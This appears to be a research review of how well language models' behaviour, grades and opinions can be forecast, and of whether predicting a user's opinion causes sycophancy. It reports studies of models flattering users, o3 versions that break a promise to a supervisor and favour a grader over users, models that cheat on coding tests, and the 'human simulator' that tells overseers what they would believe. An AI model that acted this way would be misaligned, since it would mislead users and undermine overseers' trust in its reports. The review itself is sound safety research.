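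In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) had models predict how a second model would grade their answers. The aim was to let a small model on a phone pass a question to a larger one when it predicted a poor grade. The study used 11 open models and five sets of questions, on subjects such as medicine and programming. Llama 3.3 70B graded each answer "great", "ok" or "bad". Without help, the larger reasoning models often predicted their grades fairly well, while the smaller models typically did no better than guessing.

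Smaller models made better predictions with a report card in the prompt, which listed the model's most common grade on each set of questions, or after fine-tuning on past grades. The average improvements reached 55% with the report card and 52% with fine-tuning. With a report card, however, a model that usually fails at competition mathematics only has to recognise a competition problem and repeat the usual grade. That may be enough to decide when to ask a larger model, but it doesn't require predicting how the judge will grade a particular answer.

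When a question has a correct answer, a forecaster can predict fairly well whether another model will get it right by estimating the question's difficulty and the model's capability. Those estimates don't help predict opinions, such as whether the model would support a car ban, because a highly capable model could take either side.

### Predictors that don't rely on a model's stated forecast

A researcher can also train a simple statistical predictor on data from the target model. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-Box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) asked models follow-up questions and recorded the probabilities of their responses. A linear predictor trained on these probabilities could predict whether a model's answer was correct, sometimes better than linear predictors with access to the model's internal activity. It could also distinguish between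 models and detect a hidden instruction to answer wrongly. The method relies on the pattern of the responses, so they can be useful even if they are not accurate self-descriptions. The tests did not cover predicting models' opinions.

A model's internal activity can be used to make forecasts before it has written anything. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, answer 500,000 prompts from real conversations four times each. They recorded one layer's activity as the model read each prompt, and that layer's average activity over each answer. They then trained other networks to predict the average answer activity from the prompt activity. The best version of their main design explained 87% of the variation in average answer activity on new prompts, and 73% and 68% on two other collections of prompts.

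Some of their networks forecast a distribution of answer activity, which is closer to forecasting how a model's answers to a question would divide. One of these ranked prompts well by how much the answers would vary, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but it overstated the variation by about half. On one of the other collections, it forecast nearly twice the actual variation. The forecasts also contained some information about whether answers would show behaviour such as deception.

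The method also worked across model families. The activity of the older Qwen2.5-7B as it read a prompt predicted the answer activity of Qwen3.5-9B, and of Google's Gemma 4 12B, nearly as well as the target model's own activity did. The researchers trained each forecasting network on the target's answers, so Qwen2.5 only had to represent the prompt in enough detail for the network to learn how the target responds. The result therefore doesn't mean that the three models would give the same answers.

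These results do not yet amount to an opinion forecast. Average activity reflects everything about an answer, including its subject, language and format. Two replies about car bans may have similar average activity even if one supports the ban and the other opposes it, so a network could explain most of the variation without predicting which side a reply takes. Testing whether it can predict this would require many answers to contested questions, sorted by the side they take.

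### Predicting how a group of models will divide

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to an opinion forecast in *Consensus is Not Verification*. They gave five open models, from Gemma 3 4B to Qwen3-235B, yes-or-no questions about common sense, general knowledge, expert subjects and future events. Each model answered every question many times and predicted what share of responses would be "yes". The models were substantially better at predicting the group's answers than at identifying the truth.

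Much of that difference could come from similarity between the models' answers. On the small set of expert questions, the models were right 5.7% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that always predicted that the others would share its answer would usually have predicted the group correctly, even though that answer was wrong. The researchers would have to compare the models' predictions with this simple rule to find out whether those predictions reflected anything more than similarity.

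The similarity went beyond shared knowledge. When researchers showed models a random string of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, some pairs had a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35. This measure of agreement is 0 for chance agreement and accounts for both models favouring the same letter. Models therefore seem to react alike even to meaningless details of a prompt, which could make them agree on a survey question for reasons unrelated to its subject.

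All these yes-or-no questions had correct answers, or would once the event took place. For questions without correct answers, the most direct evidence comes from Naphade and colleagues' moral dilemmas, on which models forecast one another somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing. This result is more informative because the researchers had chosen dilemmas that divided models, which made a forecaster's own answer a less reliable guide to another model's. But dilemmas written for an experiment differ from public controversies, on which developers may have trained their models to avoid taking sides. No researchers in these studies asked one model to forecast the percentages another would give on a public controversy and then compared the forecast with the forecaster's own answers.

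## Whether predictions help people oversee models

Nobody can check everything a widely used model does, so the people responsible for it have to choose what to check. They could use the model's statements to forecast its behavior. They could also forecast how a panel of people would judge its output and how much the panel's members would disagree. On harder questions, they could try to forecast what people would conclude after hearing the arguments.

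### Forecasting conduct from explanations

Suppose a model concludes that a patient has heart disease and explains that the patient's age was decisive. If the explanation is accurate, it should help an observer predict what the model would conclude about a similar but younger patient. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a test on this idea. A predictor model sees a case, the first model's answer and a slightly different case. It predicts the first model's answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it. If $A$ is the predictor's accuracy, the normalized simulatability gain is

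$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that a predictor achieves when given the explanation. A predictor whose accuracy rises from 70% to 79% has gained 9 of a possible 30 points, for an NSG of 30%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and moral dilemmas. Explanations raised the average accuracy of five predictors for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gives an NSG of 11% to 37%.

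Any plausible explanation might help a predictor, even one from a different model. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The table gives the NSG for the top three models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Outside explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
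| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations did better than an outside model's in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, even when the outside model was stronger. This is some of the best evidence for privileged access in recent models. For oversight, the size of the advantage matters more, and outside explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Someone who distrusts a model could therefore have a different one explain its answer and lose little of that benefit.

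The main objection to relying on explanations is that they help on average but can fail badly in particular cases. About 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. Moral dilemmas, the task closest to contested questions, had an average NSG of only 6%, compared with 43% for diagnosing diabetes.

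Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of this. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 78%, but explanations produced 36%. The models had no obvious reason to hide how they decided, so the results may not carry over to a model that has one. A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave differently from its forecast once people rely on it.

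### Forecasting decisions from stated probabilities

A stated probability is easier to check against later decisions than an explanation. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Of the 16 questions they asked about each case, one asked for a probability, two for a rougher judgement of likelihood and 13 for a decision.

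Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number could account for all the answers about a case. They call this number, $z$, the model's degree of belief, and assume that the chance of choosing an action rises with it:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(a_j=1)}{1-\Pr(a_j=1)}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

Here $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ describe how decision $j$ depends on the belief. A large $\beta_j$ means the model switches sharply from refusing to acting as $z$ passes some threshold.

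For the most capable models, forecasts based on the stated probability put cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, the stated probability alone provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. It predicted weaker models' decisions much less well.

Some of the decisions were equivalent. Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of kidney disease at 25%, and it is told that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm. It should order the test, because the chance is above the threshold of 1/(4+1), or 20%. A bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise has the same threshold. Weaker models often required a higher probability to take the bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models that Smolin and Wilder examined in detail, followed the intended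 thresholds most closely.

Blandfort and Pawar, by contrast, found that models could barely predict their own rates of behaviour, but the tasks were different. Smolin and Wilder's models only assessed the patient or the game, and a statistical program used those assessments to forecast the models' decisions. Asking a model about a situation may therefore be more useful than asking how it would behave in it.

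The probability should come from the conversation in which the model will decide. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason before stating a probability, about half the variation in their answers to the same case depended on which line of reasoning they happened to produce. The study also covered only single decisions about events that either happen or don't, which leaves out questions such as whether to ban cars from a city centre. Nobody has shown that a model's stated support for a ban would predict its advice to a mayor equally well.

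### A simulated panel that keeps disagreement visible

Overseers also have to judge what models and their users write, and people often disagree on these judgments. Suppose a platform asks 100 raters whether each of two comments is harassment, and 55 say yes to the first and 98 to the second.

| | 55 of 100 say yes | 98 of 100 say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Harassment | Harassment |
| Correctly predicted share | 55% | 98% |
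| Chance that five new raters reach the opposite majority | 41% | Under 0.01% |

A moderation system that learns only from majority labels will treat the two comments alike, even though the first comment's label would often change with different raters. A system that predicts the share of raters who would choose each label could remove the second comment and send the first to a human moderator.

The share doesn't show who disagrees. Suppose half the raters were women, and 70% of the women but only 40% of the men called the first comment harassment. The expected yes vote would be 62.5% on a panel of nine women and three men, but 47.5% on a panel of three women and nine men, which reverses the decision. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) designed a system in which a moderator explicitly chooses the make-up of the jury. They trained a model to predict how each rater in a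 large dataset of online comments would label a new comment. The program repeatedly draws raters who match the moderator's choice, predicts their votes and shows how the votes split.

When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries for a system that predicts how individual jurors would label content, their choices changed 14% of the classifications. The system's error in predicting individual jurors was about 40% lower than that of a standard model trained on combined labels. But it needs many labels from identifiable people, which a platform won't have for a new kind of content.

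A language model could predict the panel's vote without such labels. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chatbot replies. They used models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters and gave them the raters' guidelines. As in the survey research, asking a model to state the share of raters who would choose each label predicted how they would split much better than asking it repeatedly for a single label. Repeated answers were better at predicting the majority label, so a test of majority labels alone would favour the worse method for predicting how raters split.

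The next table gives the average error in the predicted share, in percentage points, only for items on which at least a third of raters were in the minority. The first two columns of results are for ordinary post-trained models. The third is for DeepSeek-R1 and related models, which were trained with rewards for correct answers to problems such as mathematics. The last is for ModernBERT, a small model that the researchers trained on thousands of human labels.

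| Task | No reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning | R1 models | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 27.2 | 20.2 | 24.0 | 9.4 |
| Hate speech | 23.3 | 20.7 | 22.2 | 24.6 |
| Positive emotion | 29.4 | 23.7 | 26.0 | 14.8 |
| Negative emotion | 27.9 | 21.7 | 26.1 | 15.3 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 22.3 | 19.3 | 24.6 | 13.8 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped the ordinary models, but the R1 models reasoned at greater length and still did worse than them on every task. In a sample of 40 cases, Ni and colleagues found that R1 usually assumed all raters would apply the guidelines the same way, while its ordinary counterpart considered the raters' different backgrounds.

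All the language models in the table did worse on average than a forecast of 50% for every item. The raters were so divided that this forecast could never be off by more than about 17 points. The comparison is harsh because the models didn't know that the researchers had selected divided items, but it shows that the models leaned too strongly to one side on the cases that most needed a human moderator.

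ModernBERT's result on chatbot preferences is also less impressive than it looks. On randomly chosen pairs of replies, its predictions barely correlated with how much people disagreed (0.003), so it may have predicted fairly even splits everywhere. The best language model setting reached a correlation of 0.23 on those pairs and 0.46 on hate speech, though even a perfect forecaster would score below 1 with so few raters per item.

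Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models by having each label the emotion in 2,000 Reddit comments, 40 times per comment. The spread of a model's answers correlated only weakly with the spread of people's answers (0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for a small model trained on human labels). However, the study measured spread from repeated answers, which Ni and colleagues had found to be the weaker method.

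### Using disagreement between models

A panel of different models may identify divisive cases better than one model answering repeatedly. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared how three doctoral students and 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, classified the same texts from 14 political science studies. In the studies where the students agreed more, two randomly drawn models disagreed about 7.5% of the time on texts the students classified unanimously and 25% of the time on those they disagreed on. The pattern was almost the same in the other studies.

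*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) found that models need to come from different companies for their answers to vary much. Prompts that told a model to imitate particular experts, using their writing and dissertations, produced relatively little variation. The models from different companies were less accurate where they disagreed. A single model's answers can also show that a question is hard if the model is allowed to decline. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) offered models the answer "Unknown/Hard to Say" and found that they were less certain on questions where human annotators agreed less.

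Agreement between models is weaker evidence that people agree. On the texts that split Nakamura's students, two models gave the same answer three times out of four. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that any two models disagreed on 10% to 20% of items when rating safety, and cites earlier findings that people disagree more than models do. Moderators can therefore use a panel of models to add cases to their queue, but agreement among the models isn't a good reason to remove any.

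Some disagreement also comes from unclear rules, which an overseer should clarify before asking a panel to vote. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one study, agreement between the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clearer rules won't settle a conflict of values, so someone must then decide whose votes count. A simulated panel may misrepresent the groups that this decision is meant to include. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, still describes simulating raters with language models as methodologically limited.

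### Forecasting what people would conclude after reflection

A panel's first reaction may be a poor guide to what its members would think if they knew more. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Hubinger proposed training a model to predict people's views after they had heard the arguments. The training uses two models and a person:

1. A forecaster predicts what the person will think of a question at the end of the process.
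2. An arguer writes whatever would move the person's view furthest from that prediction.
3. The forecaster sees the argument and predicts again, and the process repeats until its predictions stop changing.
4. The person reads the arguments and answers. Training rewards the forecaster for having predicted this answer, and the arguer for how far each argument moved the forecast.

The developers then discard the arguer and use the forecaster.

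The name comes from prediction markets, where a share might pay $1 if an event happens. Suppose shares in "this person will support the car ban" cost 60 cents, and a trader knows an argument that would raise the chance of support to 75%. Each dollar spent on shares would then return $1.25 on average. Traders can profit like this until no remaining argument would move the price, so a stable price reflects even the arguments that nobody has made yet.

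Hubinger wants the arguer to optimize only for the current round, because an arguer that planned ahead could get more reward by releasing its information in small pieces. He also acknowledges that people might find false arguments more convincing than true ones. He hopes to counter this by letting the arguer question earlier versions of itself and inspect their internal workings, so that it would gain by exposing its own earlier lies.

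A commenter on the post objected that market making requires the person to reach the right answer from the arguments, which is harder than judging a debate. Suppose two debaters disagree about the sum of 1,000 numbers, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. One debater can point to the half of the list where the other's total is wrong, then to half of that half, and expose the error in about ten steps. Under market making, the person would need about 1,000 steps to work out the sum.

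One remedy is to allow arguments based on the forecaster's own answers to smaller questions, such as the sum of each half. This works for arithmetic because each question breaks down into easier ones, until the person can check the answers. It's much less clear how to break down a question about car bans, and without easier questions to check, two unsupported answers could be used to justify each other.

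Hubinger presented no experiments. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) has since applied market making to groups of language models that trade claims. But an estimate that the models agree on is evidence about people's considered views only if researchers also measure what people think after hearing the arguments.

### Predicting judgement and reporting the truth

A model that perfectly predicts human judgement can still give false answers, because people can be wrong about facts they can't see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The owners watch through a camera and train the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it only on simple cases where they are confident of the answer.

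Two different ways of answering would fit this training equally well. A "direct translator" reports what the system's own model of the vault implies, while a "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief later tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If the owners sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator does better in training because it reproduces them. In the same way, training could reward a model for answers that please its graders.

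A human simulator suits opinion polling, but it becomes dangerous when people treat its forecast of opinion as a report of the facts. For example, a simulated panel might approve a computer program because human reviewers would miss its flaw. The forecaster in market making is also a human simulator, though it predicts the opinion of a better-informed person. An arguer would have a reason to reveal any tampering, because doing so could change that person's mind. This helps only if the person can tell a true warning from an equally persuasive false one.

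More or better feedback doesn't remove the problem entirely. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. If an honest system and a human simulator behave identically throughout training, they get identical feedback. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce an honest system.

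One reply is to look inside the system. A human simulator has to contain some description of how people reason, and Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes proposals to detect the simulator by that description. For example, training could discourage internal activity from which a second model can easily predict human behaviour. The theorem does not cover such methods because they use more than the system's behaviour. They may be harder to apply to a good forecaster of opinion, which needs a lot of information about people for other reasons.

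Another reply is to change the training so that it no longer favours predicting human answers. In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), Hubinger examined one such method, proposed by Christiano, and found many problems with it and fixes for some of them.

### How accurate the forecasts would need to be

Predictions of a model's behavior can help people choose what to inspect even when they are far from accurate enough to replace inspection. Suppose a model takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A predictor that flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the others would leave reviewers about 10,000 actions to check, but it would miss ten harmful ones. That may be acceptable for rude replies but not for attacks on a power grid. Explanations are far from making predictions accurate enough for the second case, since even the most useful ones in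 Mayne and colleagues' tests left almost two thirds of the predictors' errors uncorrected.

The accuracy that a simulated panel needs depends on how divided people are. A forecast can be off by almost 30 points on an 80/20 case and still name the right majority. On a 55/45 case, an error of more than five points in the wrong direction reverses the answer. Ni and colleagues' language models had average errors of about 20 points or more on divided items. Even 100 real raters would have a margin of error of about ten points. If the platform only wants to choose which comments moderators see, the panel just has to rank divisive comments above the rest, which is more realistic.

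A forecast of considered opinion should at least be more accurate than assuming that nobody changes their mind. If 52% of people support a car ban now and 60% would support it after hearing the arguments, the forecast has to miss 60% by less than eight points. Where the question has a factual answer that people can't see, researchers need to score the model against that answer, using cases where someone can establish it later.

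## Whether predicting a user's opinion leads to sycophancy

A model can use an accurate prediction of a user's opinion without being sycophantic. Suppose a shopkeeper tells a chatbot that new parking rules have driven customers away, then asks whether the city should ban private cars from its centre. The chatbot can correctly infer that the shopkeeper probably opposes a ban. A sycophantic reply would use this inference to agree with the shopkeeper, saying that bans ruin small businesses and that the opponents are right. A reply that isn't sycophantic could report that 52% of residents support the ban and 48% oppose it, give each side's reasons, and use the same inference to say more about the effects on shops, because this user cares about them.

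Inferring a user's opinion is a separate step from changing the answer to match it. A model may change its answer because its training rewarded agreement. Sycophancy doesn't always require a prediction, since users sometimes state their opinions outright.

### The standard experiment

Researchers measure sycophancy by keeping the question fixed and varying what the user says or implies about their own view. Perez and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind in 2022. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) describes each item as a user profile that expresses an opinion, followed by a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or language research. The score is the share of answers that match the user's opinion.

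Suppose a model backs a car ban in 90% of conversations with supporters and 30% of conversations with opponents. It agrees with 90% of the supporters and 70% of the opponents, an average of 80%. A model that always backed the ban would agree with every supporter and no opponents, an average of 50%. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy as a change of answer caused by the user's stated belief, since a model may agree with someone for other reasons. *Pander Score* (2026) also accounts for evidence. If a shopkeeper supplies sales figures, a model that changes its answer may be responding to the figures.

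In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants, which often abandoned correct answers when a user asked "Are you sure?". They also found that people often preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to an accurate one, and that programs trained to predict people's ratings often scored the sycophantic reply higher. Many later papers concluded that training on human preferences causes sycophancy.

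### Systems that make the same inference and answer differently

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) is the best recent test of whether inferring a user's opinion is enough to cause sycophancy. Scripted users with randomly assigned opinions revealed their views to six AI systems over several turns, then asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. Later they asked the system to place them on a scale from conservative to liberal, and every system's placements followed the assigned views.

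The systems nevertheless treated the users very differently. The table shows how often each system declined to take a position on abortion, and how far its position moved between users at opposite extremes. The movements are in points on a 0–10 scale, calculated from Timoneda's regression slopes, and cover only answers in which the system took a position. The last column gives the same movement for a harmless question, whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

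| System | No position on abortion | Movement on abortion | Movement on pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | – | 7.6 |

Gemma 4 readily matched users' tastes in pizza but took no position in any of its 900 answers about abortion. At first, it set out the arguments on both sides. A system can therefore identify a user's view without adopting it. Timoneda concludes that restraint on political questions reflects developers' choices, since all six systems accommodated users on pizza.

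Declining to answer doesn't guarantee equal treatment, though. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. Its movement of 1.2 points is based on just 65 answers and does not hold after a correction for this selectiveness. Gemma 4 also leaned towards strongly liberal users while they were still describing their views, then returned to neutral.

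### Opinions that users do not state

Inference matters more when users don't state their opinion on the question. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that models could reliably identify people's politics from forum posts, including non-political ones. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT typical Republican or Democratic opinions through its memory and custom instructions. Its answers to eight questions on other subjects varied with the user's inferred politics.

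In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated inferred opinions from stated ones. They asked 13 models to comment on short news items about policy. Some prompts described the user as a member of a political group, such as "Committed Conservatives", and others included an opinion without saying who held it. A panel of models scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

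The group description alone moved every model towards the view it would expect from that group. But the models that responded most to group descriptions tended to respond least to stated opinions (rank correlation −0.76). Llama-3.3-70B's comments differed by 4.6 points between left- and right-leaning groups, and by 10.3 points between left- and right-leaning opinions. Kimi K2.5's comments differed by 15.8 points between the groups, while stated opinions moved them 5.2 points in the opposite direction. A test that used only stated opinions would have missed Kimi K2.5's response to group descriptions.

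When a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 moved 6.9 points to the right. It followed a stereotype of the group over the user's own words, rather than telling the user what they wanted to hear. The prompt may have encouraged this by describing the model as "providing an analysis for a user whose background is provided below". Fu and colleagues also did not measure how accurately each model inferred opinions, so a model that responded weakly to a group description may have inferred the user's opinion without adjusting to it, or may have inferred it poorly.

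In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately models inferred users' politics, using two weeks of real conversations with 38 students. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explained policies on ten political topics with and without a student's conversation history. The students rated how closely each explanation reflected their views and how accurately the model had described their politics. On average, the history had no significant effect on how closely the explanations reflected the students' views. But when the model understood a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored a quarter to half a point higher on this four-point rating than when it could not infer them.

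This is the most direct evidence that better prediction goes with more tailoring, but it is only a correlation. The regression did not adjust for how generously each student rated, so students who gave high marks to everything could account for part of the correlation.

Jain and colleagues tested five models for flattery by asking for advice on ten situations in which an online community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Giving the models a summary of the user's history raised the share of replies that found no fault with the user by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4, but had no significant effect on GPT-5.1. In the two models for which the researchers had accuracy ratings, the increase did not depend on how well the model understood the user's personality. Unrelated conversations also made some models more flattering, so a model apparently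 doesn't need to know much about users to flatter them.

In a larger experiment, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026) varied the user information directly. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw undue agreement from a model, each in the voice of a fictional user. Adding that user's profile raised the rate of undue agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models, while adding someone else's profile had little effect. The information in the profile therefore mattered, though a matching profile may also have made the user's claims more believable.

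The effect of a matching profile ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. If better prediction were enough to cause sycophancy, the much more capable Opus 4.6 should have been among the most affected.

### Reward for agreement

Researchers can test the effect of rewards by varying which replies training rewards while keeping the information about users the same. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated grader favour sycophantic replies. For each value, they trained one copy of the model with a grader that prioritised it and another with a grader that prioritised its opposite. For social harmony, for example, they instructed the grader to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually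 wrong".

After 1,000 training steps, the copy trained to show the value had a higher rate of undue agreement in all 20 pairs. The average difference was only 3 percentage points (39.9% against 36.9%), but it was still growing when training ended. This shows that rewards can cause sycophancy without any new information about users. We can't infer how often this happens in commercial training, because the researchers picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

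Human preferences rewarded agreement less than earlier research suggested. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets of people's choices between replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this preference appeared where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

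Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for which stage of training sycophancy appears in. They gave the Perez test to three small open models whose developers had released a version from each stage. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the user's opinion.

| Model | Base model | After training on example replies | After preference training | Final model |
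|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

The base models already matched the user about 72% of the time, although nobody had rewarded them for agreeing. A likely explanation is that a base model continues the text it is given, and the natural continuation of a conservative's self-description is a conservative's answer. The model's prediction of the user's opinion would then become its own answer. This result is the strongest support in these studies for a direct link between prediction and sycophancy.

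Later training raised agreement by 20 to 22 points, though it could have taught the models to predict a user's opinion without agreeing with it. Preference training contributed 7.2 points for Tülu 3 and little for the others. OLMo 3's largest increase came from its last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause. However, some of the example replies came from other companies' models that had been through preference training, so a reward for agreement may have affected the results indirectly. The results may also not hold for larger models.

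Neither simple explanation fits all of this evidence. Prediction can produce agreement without any reward for agreeing, at least in base models. But models that infer the same opinion can respond to it very differently after further training.

### Acting on beliefs about approval

A model can also learn what its grader rewards. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this process makes a model more inclined to act on its beliefs about the grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research, took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run, which had included no safety training.

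Models often distrust a preference stated in a prompt, or treat it as a test. The researchers therefore trained the models on invented articles and memos that presented the preferences as fact. One copy of a model version learned that the grader liked one style of code and that users liked another, and a second copy learned the reverse. If each copy wrote code in the style it had learned the grader liked, the model was acting on its beliefs about the grader. For other pairs of copies, the grader's preference conflicted with that of OpenAI's leadership or with an invented EU law.

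On average across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more strongly when it conflicted with users, leadership or the EU law. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later versions had merely learned the documents better.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the job only by using it. The paper reports how often the models broke the promise.

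| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two conditions was 16 points for the early version and 78 for the late one, although both had read the same documents. Training therefore seems to have changed how the model used its belief about approval. To check the method, the researchers applied it to gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, before and after another group had trained it in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points to 86.

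The o3 result comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, so it doesn't show that the models flatter users about politics, and the later versions sided with the grader against users. But the result suggests that a model trained this way would flatter users if it believed the grader rewarded flattery. The same model might describe a controversy fairly if it believed the grader rewarded fairness, but there would be little reason to rely on it to do so if it believed nobody was grading.

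### Keeping the prediction and changing its use

A good remedy would let the model recognise that the shopkeeper worries about losing customers without telling the shopkeeper that the ban is a bad idea. Researchers have tried to achieve this by altering a model's internal activity. Yang and colleagues gave a model the same user profile and question twice, once with the answer that agreed with the user and once with the other answer, and averaged the difference in activity over 450 items. Because the profile was the same in both runs, the difference mostly reflects agreement and contains little information about who the user is.

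Subtracting this pattern while the models answered 20 new prompts lowered their sycophancy, as rated by another model, by 5 to 11 points out of 100. Only the 11-point drop, for OLMo 3, was clearly larger than chance would produce. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports larger effects from the same kind of intervention. As the intervention's strength varied, the rate of sycophancy about opinions changed by 59 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and ranged from 63% to 82% in Gemma 3 12B. These results suggest that a model's tendency to agree can be partly separated from its information about the user, but they don't show whether the altered models could still predict the user's opinion.

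Other researchers have instead altered a model's internal representation of the user. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dashboard, built by Chen and colleagues in 2024, that displays a chatbot's estimates of its user's age, gender, education and social class. Users could change the estimates and see how the answers changed, which helped them find biased behaviour. With a similar dashboard for political views, researchers could directly test how much a model's estimate of a user's politics affects its answers.

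Simpler remedies have had limited success. Fu and colleagues gave five models political identities, including a centrist one. This changed the models' starting positions but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far users could shift them. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' training experiment, graders that prioritised values opposite to supportiveness and similar values lowered undue agreement by only about one point compared with a neutral grader. Placing a long, unrelated technical conversation between the profile and the question cut the profile's effect from 7 points to 3.9. This probably works by making the model give less weight to the whole profile, so the shopkeeper would also lose the useful detail about shops.

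Jain and colleagues suggest that a model could explain both sides when a question has several reasonable answers, but they did not test this. In Timoneda's experiment, Gemma 4's answers on abortion come closest to a test. They show that a model can give every user both sides even when it has information about the user's position. Timoneda recorded these answers only as refusals, so it is unclear whether they were equally fair to each side.

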